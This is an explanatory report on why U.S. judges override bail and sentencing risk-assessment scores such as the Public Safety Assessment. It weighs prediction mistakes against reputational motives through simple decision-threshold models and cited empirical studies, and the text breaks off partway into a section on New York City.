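# Why judges override risk algorithms: mistakes or concern for reputation

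## How courts use risk scores and what counts as an override

In criminal justice, a risk assessment tool is a formula that turns facts about a defendant, mostly age and criminal record, into a number or level. This risk score estimates the chance that the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. Many U.S. courts give the score to judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and some give one to judges at sentencing. The score often comes with a recommendation, such as release or detention, that officials have set in advance for a range of scores. The judge makes the final decision and often departs from the recommendation, which is called an override.

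Researchers disagree about why judges override risk scores. One explanation is that judges misjudge risk, releasing people who are likely to get into trouble and holding people who are not. Another is that they are protecting their careers, because a release that goes wrong can bring blame, bad press or a lost election. The judge may also know something that the formula leaves out or have a lawful aim besides reducing risk, or the formula may be wrong.

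The best-documented tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a nine-factor formula from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures that courts can use for free. *Implementing the PSA*, a running list kept by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts adopt the tool, names four states that use it everywhere (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities elsewhere, three of which adopted it in 2026. About 94 million people live in these places. Other places use other tools. *National Landscape*, an undated web page covering all kinds of pretrial tools, reports that at least one county in almost every state uses one, and its accompanying database covers more than 1,000 counties. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) notes that comprehensive data on adoption remain limited and that judges often treat algorithmic recommendations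 as advice. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) cites an older count of 28 states that use risk tools in sentencing.

### From arrest to decision

After police arrest someone and book them into jail, staff calculate the person's risk score. For the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), they use only official records. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) excludes juvenile history and anything the person reports in an interview. Other places have relied on interviews. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that suspended its locally built tool in early 2020, when the pandemic stopped in-person interviews.

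The defendant comes before a judge within 24 to 48 hours of arrest. The judge can release the person on a promise to return (release on recognizance), add conditions such as regular check-ins or a location monitor, require money as security, or refuse release. In general, the judge should consider only danger to the public and the risk that the defendant will not return to court, since guilt and punishment are decided later. Researchers use "misconduct" to mean either a missed court date or an arrest for a new offence while on release.

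Money bail makes the distinction between release and detention less clear. In the mid-Atlantic city, defendants typically have to put down 10 per cent of the bail amount, and they stay in jail if they cannot. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent the next 83 days in jail awaiting trial.

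Judges make these decisions in minutes. In the mid-Atlantic city, they generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing itself lasted less than five minutes over a video link, almost never with a prosecutor present. Stemen and Griffin, in *Some Observations*, timed hearings in four Illinois counties in 2022 and found that nearly all took between four and six minutes. Depending on the county, judges gave no reasons for their bond decisions in 49 to 88 per cent of cases. In September 2023, a law took effect that abolished cash bail in Illinois and tightened the procedure. Hearings at which the prosecution sought detention then grew longer, with medians of 10 to 30 minutes, and judges always gave reasons. Utah has done away with the first hearing. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, ran a trial in four Utah counties where the judge made the initial decision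 on paper. The judge had the charges, a paragraph or two by the arresting officer, whatever criminal history the judge chose to look up and, in about half of cases, chosen at random, the PSA.

Researchers who study overrides have to infer motives from the pattern of decisions when judges give no reasons. If the judges decided from a file, researchers can at least read the same file.

Sentencing comes after conviction, which in 90 to 95 per cent of cases results from a plea bargain. The judge may impose a fine, probation, or time in jail or prison. Judges consider the likelihood of reoffending here too, but also the gravity of the crime, the defendant's remorse and society's sense of what the offence deserves. The tools usually predict only reoffending. Ludwig and Mullainathan use the term "omitted payoff bias" for the error of treating that prediction as the judge's only concern. A judge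 who imprisons a low-risk offender for a cruel assault may have assessed the risk correctly. The legal question at bail is narrower and closer to what the tools predict, which helps explain why so much of the research concerns bail.

### How a points tool works

The PSA's designers drew on about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. The tool uses nine factors: the person's age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier misdemeanour convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Staff score it by simple addition, with separate totals for missing court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. The first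 two totals convert to scales from 1 to 6, and the third to a "violence flag" that is either on or off.

Police might, for example, arrest a 22-year-old for a non-violent offence while another charge is pending. The person has one misdemeanour conviction and missed one court date in the past two years. The calculation below uses the weights in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

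| Fact on record | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One recent missed court date | 2 | 1 | – |
| **Total points** | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| **Result** | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no flag |

A 23-year-old with the same record would get no points for age, so the new-arrest score would drop from 5 to 4. The score does not include jobs, family ties or the strength of the evidence.

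Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude in *Man and Machine* that most risk tools in use around the world appear to rest on older actuarial statistics. They could identify only one working example of advanced machine learning in the prediction of crime risk, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The accuracy of the older tools is usually measured by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who went on to misconduct had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In one systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial tools had values between 0.64 and 0.73, which is clearly better than chance but leaves plenty of room for a judge with good additional information to improve on the score.

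### The score and the recommendation

A score of 5 is an estimate of risk, and someone still has to decide how much risk is too much to allow release. PSA scores mean the same thing in every jurisdiction, but the assessment does not include a recommendation to release or detain. Local officials write a table that matches scores to release conditions. Two counties could both give the 22-year-old above a 4 and a 5, and one could require a monthly phone call while the other required cash bail.

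In the mid-Atlantic city, the cut-off for recommending detention was high. Only defendants with a new-arrest score of 6, about 16 per cent of cases, were recommended for detention. Another 25 per cent were recommended for release with no conditions, and the rest for release with check-ins by phone or in person. If officials had set the cut-off at 5, more defendants would have been recommended for detention, even though their estimated risk would have been the same.

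Where to set the cutoff for high risk is a policy choice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a 35 per cent risk of reoffending should count as high, and whether the cutoff should be lower for violent crimes. Data alone cannot settle this, because a lower cutoff flags more people who would not reoffend, while a higher one misses more who would. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, either the tool's builders or a government agency may make the choice, or they may make it together. A score also doesn't have to come with a recommendation. Kentucky used scores without one from 1976 until 2011, when its legislature added one.

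So a judge may accept the risk estimate and still override the recommendation, because the judge wants a stricter or looser cut-off than the officials chose.

### Harsh and lenient overrides

A harsh override is a decision to detain, set money bail or imprison when the recommendation was more lenient. Angelova and colleagues reproduce the report on one defendant with a missed-court score of 5, a new-arrest score of 4 and a recommendation of release with in-person check-ins. The report also showed that the defendant was homeless and charged with endangering the welfare of children, and a pretrial officer had urged the judge to be stricter. Keeping this defendant in jail would be a harsh override. The defendant's homelessness and the officer's concerns are private information, meaning facts that the judge sees but the tool does not use.

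A lenient override is a decision to release a defendant, or to spare them prison, when the recommendation was harsher. For example, a judge might release a defendant whose new-arrest score of 6 led to a recommendation to detain, because the charge is a minor drug offence.

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent of all recommendations. In Utah, by contrast, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often than strict ones. Imai and colleagues found that, of the cases in which judges saw the PSA, 46.1 per cent ended in cash bail despite a recommendation of release on recognizance, and about 5 per cent ended in release despite a stricter recommendation. Judges therefore overrode roughly 72 per cent of the lenient recommendations and 16 per cent of the strict ones.

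Some of this contrast comes from how the outcomes are counted. The Utah figures treat cash bail as harsh whether or not the defendant pays, whereas Angelova and colleagues count a defendant who pays as released, and the cut-offs also differ. In the Utah cases where judges did not see the PSA, they still set cash bail in about 80 per cent of those where it would have recommended release. Much of the apparent resistance to the tool is therefore what these judges would have done without it, so a high override rate on its own is poor evidence of either bad judgement or timidity.

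### Visible and invisible errors

If a judge releases someone who then robs a shop, there is a victim, a police report and perhaps a headline, and the judge's name is on the release order. But if a judge detains someone who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble, no one can show that release would have gone well. McKay points out that lenders also never learn whether an applicant they turned away would have repaid the loan, and suggests that seeing only one kind of mistake may push people towards the harsher choice.

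Only release can produce a public failure, so a judge who fears blame has a reason to detain even when the risk is low. The reputational explanation rests on this asymmetry, but the asymmetry could also mislead a judge who doesn't care about reputation. Such a judge hears about the releases that went badly but never learns which detentions were needless, and could sincerely come to overestimate risk.

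### The selective labels problem and the judges' rota

Like judges, researchers cannot see how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose that 100 defendants have the same score and a judge releases 80 of them, of whom 16, or 20 per cent, go on to commit misconduct. The other 20 are in jail, so there is no outcome to record for them. If the judge chose them at random, about 20 per cent of them would also have committed misconduct if released. If the judge noticed a real warning sign that the tool does not use, the rate might be far higher and the detentions justified. If the judge reacted to something irrelevant, the rate might be no higher than for the released defendants, or even lower.

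This is the selective labels problem: outcomes, which statisticians call labels, exist only for defendants who were released. Assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score doesn't solve it, because that presumes the judge knew nothing useful beyond the score, which is the point in dispute. The missing outcomes can also make it impossible to draw any conclusion. When Angelova and colleagues assumed first that none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and then that all of them would have, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the tool ranged from 0 to 98 per cent.

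Court scheduling offers a way around the problem. In the mid-Atlantic city, some 60 judges took turns in a court that sat around the clock, so the judge a defendant saw depended on the time of arrest and the judges' rota. Economists call this quasi-random assignment. Cases were not assigned by lottery, but judges on comparable shifts saw similar defendants on average, and Angelova and colleagues confirmed that their caseloads matched on the characteristics in the data. Judges also differ widely in strictness. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that in New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges had a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the least lenient fifth.

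Suppose one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80 of 100. If their caseloads are alike, the lenient judge's records include outcomes for the kind of people the strict judge kept in jail. A researcher can take the lenient judge's 90, treat the ten with the highest risk scores as if they had stayed in jail, and count the recorded misconduct among the other 80. If that count is lower than the count for the strict judge's 80, selecting by risk score worked better than the strict judge's decisions about whom to hold.

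This comparison gives no information about the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge detained. For them, researchers have to extrapolate from the trend across judges or test whether their conclusion holds under a range of assumptions. The method also works only if the court assigns cases to judges without regard to their content. If a court sends violent charges to its strictest judges, strict and lenient judges will see different kinds of defendants, and a difference in misconduct could come from the defendants instead of the judges' decisions.

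## The two explanations and why they can produce the same decision

Misjudged risk and fear for reputation enter a bail decision at different points, and a simple decision rule shows where. Releasing a defendant may lead to misconduct. Detaining one takes away the person's freedom, perhaps costs them a job, and fills a jail bed. Let p be the probability of misconduct that the judge believes in, M the cost to the judge of misconduct by someone on release, and D the cost of detention. The judge releases the defendant if

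p × M < D

and otherwise detains. "Cost" here means the weight that the judge gives to an outcome, whatever the reason.

Dividing both sides by M gives the judge's release threshold, D/M, the highest risk at which the judge will still release a defendant. Only the ratio matters, so we can set D to 1. If M is then 5, the judge considers one case of misconduct as bad as five detentions, and the threshold is 20 per cent. Angelova and colleagues use a rule of this kind to analyse the judges in the mid-Atlantic city. In their model, each judge releases everyone whose risk, as that judge perceives it, is at or below the judge's own threshold.

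A prediction mistake is a wrong belief about a defendant's risk, given the information the judge has, so it distorts p. A reputational motive adds to M the blame the judge personally expects if a release goes wrong, but does not change p.

### One detention, two reasons

Suppose a defendant's true risk is 12 per cent and the recommendation is release. D is 1, and M is 5 for a judge who considers only the harm from misconduct. With a correct belief about the risk, that judge would release the defendant, because 0.12 × 5 is 0.6, which is less than D. Judge A wrongly believes the risk is 25 per cent. Judge B knows it is 12 per cent but fears blame, which doubles M to 10.

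| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Believed risk (p) | 25% | 12% |
| Cost of misconduct to the judge (M) | 5 | 10 |
| Release threshold (D/M) | 20% | 10% |
| Expected cost of release (p × M) | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| Decision | Detain | Detain |

Both judges make the same harsh override and their court files look the same, but the remedies differ. An accurate risk score might persuade Judge A to release the next such defendant. It would not change the decision of Judge B, who already judges the risk correctly and would need some protection from blame.

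Looking at more of their cases may not help. Suppose a judge sets M at 5 but believes that every defendant is twice as risky as they really are. This judge releases a defendant if 2p × 5 is less than 1, where p is now the true risk. Judge B releases if p × 10 is less than 1, which is the same condition, so the two judges make the same decision about every defendant. Both release people whose true risk is 6 or 9 per cent and detain people whose true risk is 12, 18 or 40 per cent. (Doubling a risk above 50 per cent would give an impossible probability, but a judge who thinks misconduct is certain detains the defendant anyway.) The same reasoning applies to any other multiple, so a uniformly pessimistic judge and a uniformly cautious one can leave identical records, however many cases they decide.

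The same problem arises outside the courts. A homeowner who buys a lot of flood insurance may think a flood is likely, or may have more to lose. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, says it is well known that choices alone cannot reveal a person's beliefs unless the researcher assumes that the person's stakes are the same whichever outcome occurs. Tsakas proposes observing choices about a second event in which the person has no further stake once the first outcome is fixed. The researcher can infer from those choices what the person believes about the second event under each outcome of the first, and work back to the person's belief about the first. A judge's ordinary bail decisions include no such second event, because they record only whom the judge released and on what terms.

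### The ranking test and its limit

Researchers can learn more by looking at which defendants a judge detains as well as how many. Judge B releases every defendant whose risk is below 10 per cent and detains everyone above it. That is stricter than a 20 per cent threshold, but everyone Judge B releases is still less risky than everyone Judge B detains. Uniform caution lowers the threshold for detention without changing how defendants rank by risk.

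Most prediction mistakes change how a judge ranks defendants by risk. Suppose a judge uses the ordinary threshold, detaining defendants whose risk exceeds 20 per cent, but puts far too much weight on unemployment. The judge believes that a jobless man with a true risk of 8 per cent has a risk of 30 per cent, and that a man with a steady job and a true risk of 22 per cent has a risk of 15 per cent. The judge therefore detains the first man and releases the second. A judge with correct beliefs about their risk would not make both decisions under any single threshold.

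Angelova and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they compare a judge with the tool at the same release rate. A judge who overrides only because of a different threshold still releases the people whom the tool ranks as safest, just more or fewer of them. The misconduct rate among those people will match the tool's rate when the tool releases the same share of defendants. A higher rate means that the judge ranks defendants less accurately than the tool does, and a lower rate means that the judge is more accurate.

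A judge can pass the ranking test and still make prediction mistakes, because a judge who doubles every defendant's risk still ranks them correctly. Failing the test points to a mistake only if misconduct does the judge the same harm regardless of who commits it. That assumption is doubtful where reputation is concerned, because a newspaper may ignore a shoplifter who steals again but give heavy coverage to misconduct by a man on release for assault.

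Suppose that only violent charges carry the extra blame. For a defendant charged with theft, M stays at 5 and the threshold is 20 per cent. For a defendant charged with violence, M is 10 and the threshold is 10 per cent. A judge with correct beliefs about risk will detain a violent case with a risk of 12 per cent, since 0.12 × 10 is 1.2, and release a theft case with a risk of 18 per cent, since 0.18 × 5 is 0.9. This looks like a prediction mistake on the ranking test because the judge has released the riskier defendant and detained the safer one, even though the judge predicted both risks correctly.

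The kind of misconduct can matter in the same way. Suppose one defendant has a 20 per cent chance of missing a court date and no chance of doing anything worse, while another has an 8 per cent chance of committing a violent crime. If the judge gives a missed date a weight of 2 and a violent crime a weight of 20, the weighted risk of release is 0.4 for the first defendant and 1.6 for the second. The judge therefore releases the first and detains the second, but a researcher who counts all misconduct equally will conclude that the judge released a 20 per cent risk and detained an 8 per cent one. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties. They write that if thresholds vary between types of defendant, a judge who does worse than the tool has still fallen short of the legal mandate, but misjudged risk may not be the only reason.

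Researchers can fix the test by comparing defendants only with others facing the same type of charge. Among violent cases, a judge who fears blame equally in all of them should still release the safer defendants first. But a judge who mistakenly believes that everyone charged with violence is twice as risky as they are, and who judges theft cases correctly, also ranks defendants correctly within each group. Comparing within groups therefore avoids counting fear of blame as a mistake, but it also misses this real mistake. It also requires the researcher to know which facts attract blame. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves that if every recorded characteristic may affect the judge's preferences, any pattern of decisions is compatible with correct beliefs, provided that detained defendants could have been at least as risky as released ones with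 the same characteristics.

### Avoiding blame

"Concern for reputation" covers two motives that push judges in different directions. One is the wish to avoid blame. Economists have studied it in experts who choose between a safe option, which reveals nothing about their judgement, and a risky one, which visibly succeeds or fails. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, show that such an expert recommends the risky option only if the chance of success exceeds a cut-off:

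cut-off = L / (G + L)

L is the value of the reputation an expert loses after a visible failure, and G is the value of the reputation gained after a visible success. If L is nine times G, the cut-off is 9 / (1 + 9), or 90 per cent. Release is the risky option in a bail court, so a judge who followed this rule would release only defendants with at least a 90 per cent chance of staying out of trouble. This is equivalent to Judge B's threshold of a 10 per cent risk.

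The formula also shows why blame alone cannot explain judges' decisions. Hardly anyone notices when a defendant comes back to court as promised, so G is close to zero for a bail judge and the cut-off is close to 100 per cent. A judge who cared only about blame would detain almost everybody. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city followed most recommendations to release, so they must also care about something else, such as the harm that detention does or pressure to keep the jail population down. Lukyanov and Vlasova offset blame with a bonus for successes, which adds to G and makes the expert bolder.

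*Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) also attributes excessive caution to concern for reputation. Safe advice produces no evidence about the adviser's ability, so advisers with careers to protect withhold some risky recommendations that would have been worth making. Lukyanov and Vlasova also predict that if a visible failure hurts a respected expert more than an obscure one, and a success does not make up the difference, respected experts will take fewer risks and succeed more often when they do. That pattern would be hard to interpret among judges, because experienced judges might also release fewer people who go on to misconduct simply by being better at spotting them.

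A judge expects less blame for a bad outcome if the decision matched a recommendation, because the blame is shared. This reduction in blame is reputational cover, and Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, builds a model of Kentucky bail decisions around it. Judge B's M of 10 consists of 5 for the harm itself and 5 for blame. Suppose the blame falls to 1 if the officials recommended release and rises to 15 if they recommended detention. B's threshold is then 1/6 (about 17 per cent) when the recommendation is release and 1/20 (5 per cent) when it is detention.

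So B follows the recommendation for anyone whose risk is between 5 and 17 per cent. B releases the defendant with a 12 per cent risk only if the officials recommended release. B still makes a harsh override when the risk is above 17 per cent and the officials recommended release. B makes a lenient override only when the risk is below 5 per cent and the officials recommended detention, which should be rare if the tool is any good. Blame avoidance therefore predicts that judges will very often follow recommendations and that most of their overrides will be harsh.

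Anecdotes fit the idea that lenient overrides are riskier for a judge's reputation than harsh ones. Albright cites the district attorney in Milwaukee, who faced calls for removal after a person given low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained in part that the bail was out of line with the risk assessment, and a judge could expect the same complaint. However, the judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. Judges trying to avoid blame would do the opposite, unless they had good reasons to think those defendants safe or felt that setting money bail, which some defendants then paid, was enough protection.

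### Showing skill

The other reputational motive is the wish to look good at the job. It favours overriding, because someone who always agrees with a formula gives an employer little reason to keep them. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, turns this thought into a model of a worker who forecasts an event with two equally likely outcomes. The worker has a private hunch and also sees an algorithm's forecast. The main assumptions are these:

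- The worker is either high-skill or low-skill, with equal probability. The worker knows which, and the manager does not.
- The algorithm is right more often than a low-skill worker's hunch and less often than a high-skill worker's hunch.
- The manager sees the algorithm's forecast and the worker's forecast, and later learns what happened.
- The worker wants only to raise the manager's estimate of the probability that the worker is high-skill.

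Without an algorithm, the manager can't infer a worker's skill from a forecast alone. The best way for both high-skill and low-skill workers to impress the manager is therefore to report their hunches honestly, which makes them right as often as possible. With an algorithm, forecasts would be most accurate if high-skill workers followed their hunches and low-skill workers copied the algorithm. Weitzner proves that this arrangement cannot last. If only high-skill workers overrode the algorithm, the manager would take an override as proof of high skill, so every low-skill worker would want to override it too.

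High-skill workers always report their hunches. When low-skill workers' hunches disagree with the algorithm, they sometimes follow the algorithm and sometimes override it. They override often enough that an override no longer proves high skill, and the two choices become equally good for their reputations. In Weitzner's numerical example, the low-skill worker's hunches are right 55 per cent of the time, the algorithm is right 60 per cent of the time, and the high-skill worker's hunches are right 62 per cent of the time. The low-skill worker then overrides the algorithm in more than 98 per cent of disagreements. Averaged over both types, the workers' forecasts are right 58.5 per cent of the time, so the manager would do better to use the algorithm alone.

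In Weitzner's model, low-skill workers override the algorithm more often when it is less accurate, even if it is still more accurate than they are. One reason is that overriding a weak algorithm is less likely to end in an embarrassing error. The other is that high-skill workers disagree with a weak algorithm more often, so an override looks more like a sign of skill. If the low-skill worker is right 55 per cent of the time and the high-skill worker 90 per cent, the equations imply that the low-skill worker overrides an algorithm that is right 75 per cent of the time in about 55 per cent of disagreements. If the algorithm is right only 65 per cent of the time, that rises to about 76 per cent. Pretrial tools are only moderately accurate, so on this theory judges should override them often. But an honest judge also has more reason to disagree with a weak tool, so a high override rate would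 not confirm the theory.

In this model, bad overrides come from people who know that the algorithm is better than they are. People who wrongly believe their own judgment is better would produce much the same record, and both groups would do badly on the ranking test. Weitzner offers the mid-Atlantic judges as a possible example of the behavior in the model, but concedes that some of them may be making mistakes.

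The model may not fit bail judges well, because it assumes that the manager always learns whether the forecast was right. Weitzner notes that when the decision is whether to act, this requires the result to be visible either way. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released, so no later event can show that the judge was wrong to override the recommendation. Unskilled judges can detain people against the recommendation as freely as skilled ones, so doing so should not impress anyone who thinks about it. Releasing someone against the recommendation is a better way to show skill, since the defendant may come to court and stay out of trouble, but only if someone tracks the results.

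Weitzner also says that the decisions should be consequential and not too frequent, because otherwise the manager soon learns how skilled the worker is. Bail decisions are consequential, but judges make them every few minutes. The model might still apply if nobody compiles the results, which may well be the case in many courts. It also applies only if the evaluator knows what the recommendation was. A chief judge might know, but a voter usually wouldn't. Weitzner shows that the motive disappears if the worker's long-term wage doesn't depend on performance, so judges with secure posts and no hope of promotion should feel little of it.

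*Careerist judges and the appeals process* (Levy, 2005) presents an older model that deals directly with judges. It considers a judge who wants a reputation for interpreting the law correctly and can draw on earlier decisions in similar cases. Suppose those decisions point to the right answer 70 per cent of the time. When they conflict with the judge's own reading, a judge whose readings are right 90 per cent of the time should go against them, while one whose readings are right only 60 per cent of the time should follow them. Because able judges contradict earlier decisions more often, contradiction becomes a sign of ability, and less able judges do it too often in order to look able. Weitzner's point that the logic covers any public information, not just an algorithm's forecast, suggests that an algorithm's recommendation could take the place of earlier decisions in Levy's model.

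Levy, unlike Weitzner, allows that nobody may ever find out whether the judge was right. People find out only if the losing side appeals, which is more likely when the judge has gone against earlier decisions. A reversal damages the judge's reputation, and fear of one keeps the least able judges from contradicting earlier decisions too much. In a bail court, the closest thing to a reversal is the arrest of a defendant on release, which can expose only lenient decisions. If Levy's reasoning carries over, this fear discourages lenient overrides but not harsh ones, so even a judge who is keen to show independence has some reason to show it by being strict.

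### Other reasons to override

A judge may also depart from a recommendation without misjudging risk or thinking about reputation at all.

One reason judges override risk algorithms is private information, meaning facts the algorithm doesn't have. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of decisions in Harris County, Texas, gives examples from judges' written justifications. In one case the judge knew that the defendant had been in custody in another jurisdiction, and this influenced the decision to grant a personal bond, which lets a defendant leave jail without paying money up front. The court data omitted that fact, as well as crimes committed in other counties, and some forms contained errors. Some defendants faced similar charges but had behaved very differently, and the structured data did not measure how severe an attack was. The notes on one case describe a man who dragged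 his wife, punched her again when she stood up and left her with multiple injuries, and they mention a mark on a child's cheek.

Details like these might help a judge predict what the defendant will do next. They might equally make the judge look worse in the newspaper if the release goes wrong. A researcher who learned that the judge had relied on the injuries would still not know whether the judge was trying to predict misconduct or avoid bad press. Private information can also be useless for prediction. Angelova and colleagues mention research on whether the local football team won that week and on features of a defendant's appearance, both of which may influence judges without predicting misconduct. A judge who relies on such things is using private information, but is making a prediction mistake. Only the judge's results can show whether the information was useful. If it was, the overrides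 should lead to less misconduct than the tool would have produced at the same release rate.

The law may also give the judge aims that the score does not account for. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) notes that judges ordinarily consider the risks of a missed court date and new crime "among a variety of other concerns", and that some jurisdictions direct them to weigh other factors. Which aims a judge may consider depends on the place and the stage of the case. Angelova and colleagues report that bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city receive explicit instructions to consider only the risk of misconduct, whereas sentencing judges have several lawful aims.

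A judge may also have a different release threshold because they sincerely regard crime by released defendants as twice as bad as the officials do. This judge sets M at 10 with no thought of reputation, and makes exactly the same decisions as Judge B and the judge who doubles every risk. We can separate a sincere view from a fear of blame by observing decisions as the amount of scrutiny changes, since a judge with a settled view about the harm of crime has no reason to become stricter the month before an election.

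Finally, the tool may be at fault. A short list of weighted facts can only approximate the true risk, so a judge who weighs the same public facts more sensibly will rank defendants better than the tool does, even without private information. The score may also rest on an incomplete record, as when a conviction in another county is missing from the database. Or the score may be sound, but officials may have attached a foolish recommendation to it. In all of these cases, a high override rate counts against the tool. Treating every override as the judge's failure assumes that the tool was right.

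### Whether a career-driven decision is a mistake

Judge B has assessed the risk correctly and chosen the option that is better for Judge B. The decision to detain is therefore an error by the law's aims but not by the judge's own. Under the Indiana Code of Judicial Conduct's *Rule 2.4* (2018), a judge "shall not be swayed by public clamor or fear of criticism", and the comment on the rule requires judges to decide according to the law and the facts, whether or not a litigant is popular. Under the law, the judge should set M by the harm that misconduct does. The extra 5 that Judge B adds represents harm to Judge B alone, which Judge B avoids by keeping the defendant in jail.

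One objection is that many states elect judges to make them answer to the public. If voters regard crime on release as twice as bad as officials do, an M of 10 may be the democratically legitimate figure. This objection has some merit where voters have a considered preference for stricter bail, but much less where a judge fears headlines from a single case, since needless detentions don't make the news.

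The word "mistake" has two meanings in this debate, and studies of judges' accuracy can easily conflate them. A study may show that a judge's decisions lead to more misconduct than necessary at a given release rate. That is a failure by the law's standard, but it is a prediction mistake only if the judge also had a wrong belief about risk.

Fear can also change what a judge believes. Suppose that Judge C, nervous after a colleague gets bad press, comes to see the 12 per cent defendant as an 18 per cent risk and also raises M from 5 to 7. The expected cost of release is now 0.18 × 7, or 1.26, so Judge C detains the defendant. With only one of these changes, Judge C would have released the defendant. The expected cost would have been 0.9 with the wrong belief and the ordinary M, and 0.84 with the correct belief and the higher M. We can't sensibly say what share of this detention is due to misjudged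 risk and what share to reputation, because removing either one would have prevented it.

Judge C also shows a weakness in asking judges what they believe. Judge C would honestly answer 18 per cent, and the researcher would attribute the detention to a prediction mistake. Correcting the belief would work for a while, but if fear produced it, it might return after the next scandal.

### What each account predicts

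All of these accounts can explain some harsh overrides, so researchers can learn little about which one is right from the direction of a judge's overrides alone. They can learn more from the ranking of defendants, and still more from how the judge responds to a change in circumstances. The table treats each account as if it were the only explanation.

| Account | Overrides to expect | Ranking of defendants by risk | What should change the decisions |
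|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction mistake: every risk too high or too low | Harsh if too high, lenient if too low | Correct | Accurate information about risk |
| Prediction mistake: wrong weight on particular facts | Harsh and lenient | Scrambled | Accurate information about risk |
| Blame avoidance | Few overall, mostly harsh | Correct if all misconduct brings equal blame, scrambled if violent cases bring more | Press attention, elections, a recommendation that gives cover |
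| Showing skill | Many, especially of a less accurate tool | Scrambled, although the judge knows the tool is better | Whether evaluators can see the recommendation, how secure the judge's post is |
| Useful private information | Harsh and lenient, where the extra facts point | Better than the tool's | Adding those facts to the tool |
| Lawful aims that the score omits | Concentrated in certain kinds of case | Scrambled, although the decisions may be right in law | A change in the law |
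| Different release threshold | Almost all in one direction | Correct | A new view of how bad detention or misconduct is, but not press attention |
| Faulty tool | Harsh and lenient, where the tool errs | Better than the tool's | Repairing the tool |

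## New York City: testing for prediction mistakes when judges' aims are unknown

A judge's decisions can look mistaken simply because the researcher has misunderstood what the judge cares about. Economists studying bail in New York City have made a lot of progress on this problem. Their work grew out of *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which compared the city's judges with an algorithm.

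The data cover about 1.46 million arrests between November 2008 and November 2013, of which some 758,000 led to a decision on release. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their algorithm to predict whether a released defendant would miss a court date. The algorithm used gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The choice of outcome followed the law. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the study by the federal Bureau of Justice Assistance, describes failure to appear as the only legal basis for release decisions in the city's non-felony cases. Rambachan writes more broadly that judges in the city's pretrial system are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear.

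Kleinberg and colleagues used the records of lenient judges to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at stricter judges' release rates. In their simulations, releasing defendants by predicted risk reduced misconduct by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in misconduct. Gains this large are possible only if the judges were releasing many high-risk defendants and jailing many low-risk ones.

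Kleinberg and colleagues built this algorithm afterwards from court records, so the judges never saw it, and the results are evidence of errors in judges' decisions, not of overrides. Judges did get advice from the Criminal Justice Agency, a nonprofit that interviewed people after arrest, scored them on a short points scale and told the judge whether it recommended release on recognizance. The simulations compare the algorithm with what judges decided, whatever the agency had recommended, so they don't show whether judges were right to depart from the agency's advice. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that the agency later funded the University of Chicago Crime Lab to build a new algorithm for the city.

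The simulated gains also assume that the algorithm's choices always take effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool that predicts better than judges may still not improve decisions if judges routinely disregard it.

Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the judges, which is the more serious difficulty for the question of motive. Rambachan argues that their comparison supports conclusions about judges' mistakes only under strong assumptions: all judges must have the same preferences and the same private information, and their preferences must not vary with the defendant's characteristics. A judge who is deliberately lenient with teenagers, or who dreads releasing anyone charged with robbery, violates these assumptions without misjudging anyone's risk.

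### Choices that correct beliefs cannot justify

Rambachan examines each judge separately and looks for decisions that no preferences could explain. The test allows the judge any release threshold and any private information. If the decisions are still inconsistent with correct beliefs, Rambachan concludes that the judge is making systematic prediction mistakes. Beliefs are correct in this sense if, for defendants with the same recorded facts, the judge's risk estimates average out to the true rate. The judge may still think one of these defendants riskier than another because of something seen in the courtroom.

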